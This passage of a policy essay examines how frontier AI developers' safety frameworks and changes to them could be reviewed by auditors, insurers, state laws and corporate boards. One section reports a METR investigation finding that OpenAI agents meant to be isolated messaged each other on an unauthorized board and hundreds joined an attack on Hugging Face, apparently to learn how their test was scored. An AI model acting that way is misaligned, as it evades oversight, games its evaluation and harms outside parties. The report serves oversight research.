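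### Four assurance levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale made for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's own word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
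| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues envision giving auditors access that includes the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more access at the higher levels.

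An AAL-1 audit might be enough to check a claim about how Claude performed in a biology test. An auditor would need interviews and governance records to find out whether Anthropic's researchers had objected to dropping the pledge to pause, and that would require something closer to AAL-2. Even then, the auditor could not rule out that the company had hidden a memo. That would take an AAL-4 audit, which nobody can yet carry out.

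A high level of assurance also doesn't mean the criteria were demanding. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that a company had followed a very weak framework.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and major changes to trigger a new review. They give new releases and serious incidents as examples, but a loosened framework seems just as good a reason. An auditor's finding that a company kept to its framework would be of little use once the company rewrote that framework.

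### The audit Illinois will require

Illinois is the first of the three states with a duty to justify changes to add a compulsory audit. The engrossed bill, which is the version that left the state senate, sets out the details, though the act that the governor signed may differ in places. The Illinois General Assembly wrote these rules into it:

| | What the bill requires | What it leaves to the developer or auditor |
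|---|---|---|
| Start date | A yearly audit from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, if that is later | How soon after a change the audit takes place |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | How many experts, and in which fields |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result | Which auditor to hire, and whether to hire it again |
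| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | Security rules, which can include a ban on copying and a requirement to read documents on site |
| Test | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" | How serious a lapse has to be before it counts |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days after the developer receives it | What to redact, within the limits of the law |

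The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. If it finds a material deviation from the rules, it must explain the deviation and its rationale, and give any recommendations for improvement.

The state might see little more of the audit report than the public does. The developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the bill lets the developer keep the redactions even when those offices ask for the report. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from freedom of information requests. The drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the bill does not clearly entitle them to it.

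The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the duty to justify a material modification, so the auditor would check whether the developer published a justification and met the 30-day deadline. The auditor would also have to decide whether a change the developer never explained was material. An audit could be very useful in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the auditor could ask for drafts and emails showing how staff understood the disputed sentence before the release.

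It is much less clear whether the audit covers the quality of a justification. The bill does not say what a justification must contain, so an auditor has no criterion for failing a weak one. Whether a reason too weak to justify the change still counts as a "justification" is a question of law that a court or the attorney general would have to settle. An auditor that took the strict view that it does not count could expect the developer to hire someone else the next year.

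The same section does give an auditor two indirect ways to examine a developer's reasons. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found that test data contradicted the published justification could report a violation, unless the good-faith exception applied. It also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor could check whether the developer had whatever evidence the framework required before relaxing a threshold.

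The Illinois audit could probably catch a justification that was missing, late or dishonest, though it would probably pass one that was honest but foolish. It might also come long after the change. If a developer loosened its framework in January 2029 and its next audit ended in December, the public might not see the auditor's findings until January 2030.

### What California's new laws add

California has no such audit duty. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors rather than developers.

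AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must avoid any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence and must not audit its own work. It also cannot assign anyone to the audit who was an employee of the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in that role. Licensed accountants can meet these rules by following their own profession's standards.

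The auditor must report whether the company has kept to its internal safety standards, where those are within the audit's scope, and must list anything it could not assess and any important gaps in its access. A reader could then learn, for example, that the auditor never saw the test results behind a new threshold. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

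SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's Government Operations Agency will designate them based on their technical expertise, independence and methods. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and relevant changes to its funding.

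The law states that no company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer if the auditor had warned about the problem that later caused the harm. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a narrow audit or no audit at all.

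BSA, a software industry group, called the IVO scheme premature because California had not established a general requirement for companies to undergo AI audits. The objection has some merit, since a designation is worth little to an auditor without customers. But it would be worse to require audits before deciding who is qualified to do them.

Neither law would clearly have applied to a review of Anthropic's February 2026 change, because Anthropic was changing a voluntary policy. An auditor who examined only that policy would arguably not be doing a covered AI audit and so might not even need to register.

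On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, and the registry deadline from January 2029 to December 1, 2027. In the order, he also asked for advice on requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, but he did not mention their justifications for changing a framework.

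Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under recommendations made in November, the state rather than the companies should set baseline safety standards, and developers should undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. Auditors would need licenses and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would fix the weakness in the Illinois bill, but the recommendations have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

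State standards would also give auditors a firmer benchmark. If California set a minimum level of protection against biological misuse, an auditor could check whether a company's new threshold still met it, regardless of how the company explained the change.

### Vague frameworks are hard to audit

Until then, auditors mostly have to test developers against the developers' own promises, many of which are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest scorer on every criterion would have scored 54%.

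Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor cannot easily find that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. California's requirement that developers justify changes took effect a few weeks after the study and should help.

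The scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. But the wording of these documents matters a great deal to an auditor who has to test a company against them.

Even Anthropic, the top scorer, limited what an outside reviewer would examine. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised a roughly annual third-party review that would focus on whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, not on outcomes. Such a reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic's board approved the end of the pledge to pause and consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but would not have considered whether the argument about rivals made sense.

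### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out one of the most thorough outside investigations of a developer so far when it examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. METR had about five weeks at most, because OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on July 20 and METR published its report on August 26.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how their test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

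One person spending a minute on each message or file would need about 29 working weeks to review them all. METR used AI to do it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation consumed about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free, and used a model from the same family that took part in the attack.

Few nonprofits could easily pay such a bill themselves, so a developer could make an investigation shallower by offering fewer credits. The model used for the analysis might also overlook misbehavior that resembles its own. Investigators can reduce that risk by reading a random sample themselves or repeating the analysis with another company's model.

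The investigation shows that outsiders can establish complicated facts quickly when a developer opens its records. But it covered the agents' behavior. To judge whether OpenAI's managers had good reasons for the safeguards they chose, METR would have needed to examine the managers' emails and minutes as closely as it did the agents' messages.

METR came closer to reviewing a developer's reasoning in October 2025. Anthropic had written a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but disagreed with some of the evidence and arguments behind it. A court applying the test from the airbag case would pay close attention to such flaws. A judge could use METR's comments to find where the reasoning was weak, but would still have to decide whether the weakness was serious enough to matter.

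### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. In his order six days after the essay, Newsom asked for advice on requiring every large developer to embed IVOs in its labs.

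An embedded evaluator could help most by reading proposed changes to the framework while they are still drafts and asking the people who oppose them why. A yearly auditor reads about a decision months after the company has made it, when staff may have left or forgotten their objections. An embedded evaluator might also notice when a company starts to read an old rule more loosely without changing the text, which would not appear in any justification.

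How much evaluators would learn depends on what the developer lets them see. A developer could give them office space and access to its models but keep them out of the meetings where executives discuss the framework. Evaluators would also need the right to publish, or at least to tell a regulator, when they thought a justification was misleading, because otherwise they could do little except complain to the company.

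People who work alongside a company's staff every day can also come to share its point of view. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that some of its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two might help, though they would need time to learn how each new company works.

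The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary. The companies' public statements do not make clear whether either had such evaluators in place by early December 2026.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

METR depends on AI companies for access, and its staff have said this affects them. Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor that also depends on its clients for fees has a stronger reason to please them.

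Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

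They left about half the plants under the old system as a control group. For the rest, they changed several things together:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of the plants
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

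The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fees and the repeat measurements. It does suggest that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Their incentives were the problem, so more training would not have solved it.

### Would the same changes work for AI?

The laws in Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on an audit's result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from dropping a critical auditor the following year.

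As a made-up example, suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million in profit from a developer over the next few years and would lose it all by writing an honest but harsh report. If there is a 10% chance that someone will expose a lenient report, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $50 million for honesty to be more profitable. If a regulator repeated enough of the auditor's work to raise that chance to 50%, a cost of just over $10 million would be enough. If the state assigned auditors, a harsh report would not lose the auditor any business, so even a small penalty for leniency could keep it honest.

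The need for a good reputation does not always keep auditors strict, though it is often cited as a safeguard because nobody will pay for a report that nobody believes. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had such a reputation to lose and still approved the accounts of its client Enron. It collapsed in 2002 after Enron turned out to have hidden enormous debts. Frontier AI auditors are probably in a weaker position to resist a client, since there are so few large developers. A firm with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left.

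A better reply is that a developer will show more to someone it trusts. OpenAI gave METR access to its records without being legally required to, and might have refused an auditor chosen by a state official. This is a good reason to let developers choose their evaluators while review is voluntary, but a much weaker one once a law requires an audit and sets the level of access.

Newsom's advisers seem to have accepted some of the criticism. They recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire the auditors. One of the four advisers, Professor Gillian Hadfield, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which AI developers pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses.

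An official who assigns auditors might send a cybersecurity specialist to review a biology threshold, or favor auditors who share the governor's politics. A random draw from a list of firms qualified in the relevant field would avoid both problems. But if very few firms qualify, the same one or two might be drawn every year, and some of their staff might have worked for the developer.

A changed framework also differs from a chimney because nobody can find the true quality of its justification by measuring it again. Repeat checks would work well for a developer's test results. For the reasoning, a regulator could give the same file to two auditors who did not know each other's conclusions. Agreement would be mildly reassuring, and any disagreement would show the regulator which claims to examine itself.

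### Insurers instead of auditors

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that under the leading proposals for IVOs, including the FRONTIER Act in Congress, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The developer also pays an insurer, but the insurer has to pay if the developer's model causes insured harm, so its own capital is at stake when it assesses the risk.

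Insurance is particularly attractive for reviewing a loosened framework because an insurer would judge whether the decision was sound, which compliance auditors usually avoid doing. The insurer would want to know whether the change made a disaster more likely, not just whether the right committee had approved it. It could raise the premium or refuse cover if the developer could not persuade it.

But an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to cover. Suppose a developer's policy pays up to $1 billion, and a looser safeguard would leave a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. Keeping the stricter safeguard would halve that chance and cost $10 million a year.

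| | Expected yearly loss with the looser safeguard | Saving from the stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Society | $100 million | $50 million |

The stricter safeguard is worth $10 million to society, but the insurer has no reason to insist on it. Legislators could require a much larger policy, though insurers might be unwilling to sell one. They have little data for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and one accident could lead to claims against many of their customers at once. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers already have requests pending with governments about excluding AI risks from their policies.

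The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Federal law requires reactor owners to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. It also caps their total liability, so even this system leaves losses above the cap to others. AI developers could share a similar fund, which would give each a reason to object when a rival loosened its safeguards.

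Insurers also work in private. A developer might have to give its insurer a far more candid justification than the one it published, and the public would see neither that document nor the insurer's opinion of it. A legislature could require insurers to tell a regulator whenever they raise a premium or withdraw cover because a developer changed its safety framework. The regulator would then have a warning from a company with money at stake, and could ask the developer for the reasons it had given the insurer.

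## Corporate boards

A board of directors can reject a change to a safety framework before the developer adopts it, whereas auditors, insurers and courts usually examine the change afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business, so executives act on authority that the directors can withdraw. The directors can block a change without suing anyone or getting a government's permission. No other potential reviewer can normally block a change in advance. The European Commission, for example, can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it has no clear power to stop a company from approving a looser framework.

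Directors can also ask for any document and question any employee, so the developer can legally withhold almost nothing from its board. In practice, most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, and the executives who want a change usually write the papers that explain it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

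The same board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board with the legal power to overrule its executives is much less able to use it if the staff and investors side with the executives.

### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 of the policy entitles the Trust to regular briefings and lets it request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The log lists no similar right to an outside review of a change to the policy itself.

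The Trust has more say over some decisions about individual models. Williams and Freund report that both the board and the Trust must approve if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger rivals already create. So the Trust seems to have a veto when the company uses that argument for a particular model, but the company only has to consult it before rewriting the whole policy for similar reasons, as it did in February 2026.

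If the Trust objected to a looser policy, it could try to replace the directors who had voted for it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who hold a majority of the board's seats, but it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. The Trust may not fully control that majority, however. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-member board on which the Trust directly elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. That director would have the deciding vote if the other six split evenly over a safety framework.

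The founders will also have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for its planned stock market listing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a good deal about weighing trial results against risks to patients, but he would probably need help judging a test of whether a model can sabotage its developer's research.

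OpenAI's arrangement partly comes from law enforcement. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed this, and OpenAI gave them several undertakings:

- The Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, and can halt a model's release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.
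- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- The company must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The last undertaking may not require OpenAI to tell either attorney general when it loosens a safety threshold, because that is probably not a change to governance. The committee doesn't have to approve the change first either. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. The committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decision. The committee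 is therefore a strong check on releases but a weaker one on changes to the rules, because it has to notice a bad change and then act.

As of September 2025, Google's Frontier Safety Framework makes internal management bodies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, responsible for responding to dangerous capabilities. Google does not appear to have published a rule requiring Alphabet's directors to approve changes to the framework.

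| | Who approves a change | What the more independent body receives | Public record of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the Trust | Regular briefings for the Trust | A changelog, with a longer explanation for version 3.0 |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a deputy, on employees' advice; the board can reverse it | Reports that the Safety and Security Committee asks for | A changelog |
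| Google DeepMind | Not clear | Not clear | Published descriptions of the main changes |

None of the three publishes its board's minutes or the papers directors read before deciding. An outsider can therefore learn why Anthropic says it dropped its pledge to pause, but not which objections the directors heard.

### How Delaware judges review directors

If a shareholder sues over a board's decision, a Delaware judge normally applies the business judgment rule. The judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was good for the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the decision stands if it has some rational purpose.

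This is far more lenient than the hard look in the airbag case. A board need not publish reasons, discuss the obvious alternative or answer critics, but it does have to prepare. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The ruling alarmed directors so much that the state legislature soon let companies waive directors' liability to pay damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do.

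Judges are stricter when directors may have mixed motives. If a board resists a takeover or sells control of the company, the judge applies "enhanced scrutiny" and asks whether the directors' process and decision were reasonable. If directors or a controlling shareholder stand on both sides of a deal, the judge may require them to prove its "entire fairness", meaning that both the process and the price were fair. A 2025 law made it easier to avoid this test by having disinterested directors approve the deal.

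A Delaware court would almost certainly apply the business judgment rule to a board's decision to loosen a safety framework. The directors may own shares that rise in value when a model is released early, but the other shareholders gain too, and Delaware law doesn't usually treat a gain shared by all shareholders as a conflict. Yet this is the conflict that worries the public, because directors and shareholders gain while other people bear some of the risk. Enhanced scrutiny rests on the idea that decent directors can be swayed by their own interests without noticing. That reasoning would fit this situation well, but no Delaware court appears to have applied enhanced scrutiny to it.

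### The duty to keep watch

Directors can also be liable for failing to pay attention. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. He also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) settled that a shareholder must prove the directors either made no real attempt to set up such a system or had one and consciously ignored the information it produced.

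For years, shareholders rarely succeeded in suing directors for failing to oversee a company's risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had given people listeria, killing three. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about the reports. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court replied that food safety was among the most important risks for a company that made only ice cream, and that the board itself had to try to monitor it.

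The 2021 Boeing decision applied this reasoning to a far more technical product. According to the shareholders' complaint, Boeing's board treated the first of the two 737 MAX crashes mainly as a public relations problem. The board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, and managers told it about safety when they chose to. A judge let the claim go ahead without having to decide whether the plane's software was badly designed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

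A judge who knows nothing about language models could still find out whether a developer's board had a safety committee, how often it met and whether anyone told it about a failed test. But *Caremark* is mostly about obeying the law. Judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. In 2009 they dismissed such a claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages.

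### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Suppose a board approves a looser biological-weapons threshold, an accident follows, and a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The shareholder would usually first have to show that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue them. The result would then depend mostly on how the board had behaved. The facts in this table are invented.

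| What the directors did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Read the test results and the staff's objections, argued for two hours, and approved the change | The business judgment rule protects them, even if they were badly wrong |
| Approved the change in ten minutes without reading anything | Perhaps gross negligence, but they would probably owe no damages |
| Had never arranged for anyone to tell them about dangerous capabilities | A good claim, as at Blue Bell |
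| Knew that staff were already breaking the old framework and let them continue | A good claim, because California's SB 53 makes a large developer comply with its framework |

Directors can avoid the last kind of claim by changing the framework before anyone violates it. A board that makes a reckless choice after reading all the relevant information is less likely to be held liable than one that never asks for it.

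Before suing, shareholders can demand some of a company's records, usually minutes and the papers that directors received. In *Marchand*, the minutes did not mention contamination, and the court inferred that the board had not discussed it. Directors therefore have good reason to record that they discussed safety, although their lawyers may prefer to leave out who disagreed.

People injured in the accident could not bring this kind of suit, because the claim belongs to the company. Any money the directors paid would also go to the company, which might have caused the harm.

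### What a public purpose changes

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before OpenAI's business became one. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' profits and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

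This mostly protects directors who want to be careful. If a board refused to loosen a safeguard and the company lost billions, the directors could answer that they had weighed the public's interest, as the law requires. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a LessWrong forum post, makes the stronger argument, which seems right, that the board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as it had considered their interests through a reasonable process.

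But the purpose is little help to someone who thinks the board was reckless. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy their duties in striking this balance if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe the public no duty it could enforce. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders", which is the company's reason for setting up the Trust.

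Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the company's shares. KSL gives Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion, but for listed companies $2 million worth of shares is enough. Anthropic began presenting its offering to investors on November 10, according to its *Announcements*. If it lists, a small pension fund or a campaigner with wealthy backers could bring a case, though winning would be harder.

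Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic publishes a yearly account of how well it serves its purpose. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, where the trustees can object publicly if they think the board has given up too much of the public benefit.

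On paper, OpenAI's directors have fewer interests to balance than Anthropic's. If they may not consider profit when deciding a safety question, a document showing that they loosened a safeguard to meet a sales target would be evidence that they broke their undertaking. A similar document at Anthropic might show only that its directors had weighed profit against other interests, as they are allowed to.

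### A middle course from *Zapata*

Delaware has one kind of review, from *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), in which a judge can take directors' opinion seriously and still overrule it. Zapata's directors had moved up the date on which they and other executives could exercise stock options, which saved them tax and cost the company a deduction. William Maldonado, a shareholder, sued them on the company's behalf. Four years later, the board appointed two new outside directors to a committee, which concluded that the company should drop the case.

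The Delaware Supreme Court did not want to let any shareholder continue a suit that might damage the company. It also suspected that directors would go easy on colleagues who sat where they might one day sit themselves. So it told judges to proceed in two steps:

1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for its conclusions. If it can't, the suit continues.
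2. If it can, the judge may still apply the court's "own independent business judgment" and refuse to dismiss the suit.

Judges can apply the first step strictly. In a 2003 case about Oracle, the software company, two Stanford professors investigated fellow directors, including another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. Nobody had shown that the two investigators were dishonest or stood to gain, but the judge decided that they had not proved their independence. Many people in frontier AI have worked together, invested in each other's companies or shared a house, so a committee of AI experts might also struggle to prove its independence.

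A legislature could adapt this for safety frameworks. The reviewer would first ask whether the directors who approved a change were independent of the executives who wanted it, saw the contrary evidence and had reasonable grounds. If the directors failed any of these tests, the old framework would stay in force. If they passed, the reviewer would usually accept the change but could reject one that seemed too dangerous. Because the company would have to prove its case, a lack of detail in the board minutes would count against the company rather than the critic.

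The second step fits lawsuits better than thresholds, because judges know a lot about whether a lawsuit is worth pursuing but very little about whether a model can help someone culture a virus. The reviewer could perhaps use its own judgment only on whether the benefits of a change justify the danger to outsiders, where a board's technical knowledge matters less. But a public agency working under a statute would have a better claim to decide that than an unelected judge.

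### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Under *Zapata*, a court asks whether directors had a reasonable basis for a decision. Directors could get a firmer basis from someone inside the company whose job is to check what executives tell them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose adapting the internal audit department that banks and most listed companies already have. A chief audit executive would plan what to check, the board would approve the plan, and the department would report its findings directly to the board.

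The auditors could examine the model, the surrounding systems and the company's governance. If a company loosened a biology threshold, for example, they might check whether its tests measured what it claimed, whether monitoring would catch someone misusing the model, and whether the right people had approved the change with the right information. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must already make someone responsible for assessing whether their handling of systemic risk is adequate, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results.

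Governance audits cost the least and stay useful the longest, because committees change more slowly than models. But they can miss a company's failure to follow its own procedures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had written procedures for handling security problems in 2017 but was hacked after it failed to patch a vulnerability it knew about. Auditing models is more direct, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date as people find new ways around safeguards.

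Staffing involves a similar choice, between employees and an external firm. Employees can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, and they learn how the company works in practice, but outsiders may feel that the company is reviewing itself. An external firm looks more independent, but the company has to share secrets with people who know it less well. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The chief could keep the most sensitive files in-house and give the specialists written answers instead, but the specialists would then have to trust those answers.

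Auditors who may not see enough evidence can give only limited assurance, and Gomez and colleagues want them to say so in their reports. Interviews and incident records are particularly important because policy documents show only what a company meant to do. Interviews might be the most valuable evidence for a board weighing a change to a framework, since an auditor could ask the safety staff whether they agreed with the change and report the answer directly to the directors.

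Audits are hard to schedule around model releases and changes to safety commitments. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three might appear between audits. A quick, unscheduled review still takes six to eight weeks. If a board ordered one after approving a change, it would get the result after SB 53's 30-day deadline for the justification. The board would therefore have to order the review before approving the change and make the executives wait for the result.

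The proposal is based on experience in other industries rather than a trial at an AI company, and the ratings of cost and friction are Gomez and colleagues' own judgments. An internal auditor also remains an employee, so reporting to the board protects the auditor from an angry executive only if the directors are willing to intervene. Still, this looks like one of the cheaper ways to improve a board's review, because it directly addresses the board's main weakness.

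### What the White House accord asks of boards

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of protection: controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee would receive reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator and make sure the company fixed the problems they found, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

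This is close to what Gomez and colleagues recommend, and it would give directors two sources of information besides the executives. But the committee's job is to oversee whether the controls work. Press accounts of the accord don't suggest that the committee has to approve a change to those controls or record why it agreed to one. If a company replaced a strict control with a weak one that worked as designed, both reports could still show no problems.

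The "Super Intelligence" accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but Trump called it "morally binding". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed their companies to the four layers whether or not those layers become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

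The accord might still have an indirect legal effect. If a company told investors that it had an independent safety committee and the committee never met, that statement could be misleading. A shareholder bringing an oversight claim could also cite the chief executive's public agreement that the board should provide oversight.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already resemble the fourth layer. It is harder to make such a committee independent at a company whose founder controls the shareholder vote, because the founder can usually replace a director who acts too independently.

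### Do boards bear the consequences?

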